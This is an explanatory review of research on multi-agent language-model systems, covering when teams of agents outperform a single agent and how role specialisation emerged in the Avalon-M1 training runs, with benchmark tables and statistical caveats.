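Language models that divide work have to exchange messages, which uses computing that a single agent could spend on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured this overhead on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared one agent with four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate as equals, agents under a coordinator, and agents that have a coordinator and also communicate with each other. The single agent and the teams all had the same total computing budget.

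The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a team with a coordinator 63.1%, because the team's agents could research regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On planning in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. One agent could craft an item in three steps, whereas a coordinated team assigned separate agents to the effortless jobs of looking up the recipe and checking the inventory.

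Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. The rule predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, but the statistical case for it is weak because it rests on a regression term in which extra agents help less as the single agent's score rises. That term was no longer significant ($p=0.105$) once the researchers accounted for dependence between results from the same benchmark. The term that remained significant shows only that scores are higher where a single agent's score is higher.

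According to *PACE* (2026), studies like this one also fail to separate the effect of a single agent's score from the effect of the kind of task. The financial tasks had low starting scores and split up easily, whereas the planning tasks had higher ones and had to be done in order. Either property could explain why teams helped with one and not the other. In the customer-service tests of *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent was the better choice at every capability level, even below 45%, though only two test cases were clearly below it. Customers reveal what they want bit by bit, so nobody can split the job up in advance. Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle, in the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

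In the main experiments, each team consisted of copies of one model, so differences in skill cannot explain the gains. A smaller test on a web-research benchmark mixed strong and weak models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for teams with a coordinator and three workers.

| Strong and weak model | Strong coordinator, weak workers | Weak coordinator, strong workers | All strong |
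|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash | 18 | 23 | 37 |

A strong model seems more useful as a worker than as a coordinator, but this may only reflect the number of strong models, since a team with strong workers has three and a team with a strong coordinator has one. The paper also reports inconsistent results for the team of strong Claude models, with 32 in a chart and 43 in the table. The researchers assigned the roles, so the test doesn't show whether a mixed team would have assigned them well.

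### Copies that learn to take different jobs

In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, agents of equal ability learned different behaviour because the reward favoured it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, saw a division of labour develop among language models in a similar way. Their 120-billion-parameter model runs every member of a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive, reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and writes a title and description for each. The copies then work at the same time and communicate through a message board and shared files.

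Training gives every agent's actions the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward, without estimating what each agent contributed. Each run has a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, so an organisation can earn more by working in parallel. Organisations lose reward if they hire fewer specialists than their budget allows, which encourages hiring but doesn't favour any particular job.

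Over 200 training steps, the executive changed the mix of jobs it created. The table gives the change in each job type's share of all hires, in percentage points, on the training tasks and on tests the model had not trained on.

| Field | Training tasks | New tests |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Building −25.8, verification +13.5, lead +11.5 | Building −7.7, verification +5.1, lead +4.8 |
| Science | Research −14.3 | Research −17.7, writing +9.3, verification +9.0 |
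| Deep research | Research −10.9, verification +6.4 | Research −11.5, verification +7.4, writing +5.5 |
| Business | Risk +5.8, building −4.2, execution −2.3 | Strategy and planning +7.2 |

In software teams, agents with different titles also behaved differently, which is stronger evidence of specialisation than the titles alone. The lead engineer used production tools twice as often as the other specialists and spent 6.5% of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. Early in training, 71% of opening plans on large software projects divided the code by component. By the end, 36% did, and 49% gave the code to one agent and had others test and review it. The share of hires with "lead" in the title also rose, from about 2% to 8.2%, on a set of long engineering tests with a fixed 12-hour limit, so the increase in the time limit during training is unlikely to be the whole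 explanation.

Unequal skill from training cannot have caused these roles, since all the agents have the same weights and the executive could have given any job to any copy. Training instead changed the shared model's habit of creating certain jobs and behaving according to them. A comparison with Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, suggests that the habit has to be learned. In the same kind of organisation, Nemotron did worse with eight specialists than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Avalon-M1 did better with specialists on 12 of 16, though not on most coding tests, and gained an average of 3.6 points over all 16. A single copy of Avalon-M1 that used as many tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four fifths of that gain, but took about three times as long. The organisation's main advantage is therefore speed, which a team of equals can also get by working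 in parallel.

The copies can still become unequal during a task. The executive decides which tools each specialist may use, and this limits the work each can do. Over a few hours, the lead engineer also gains knowledge its teammates lack by writing and reading code, much as Becker and Murphy's identical workers become better at the tasks they practise. Replacing the lead halfway through with a fresh copy that had the same title and tools would show how much of the lead's value comes from what it learned during the task.
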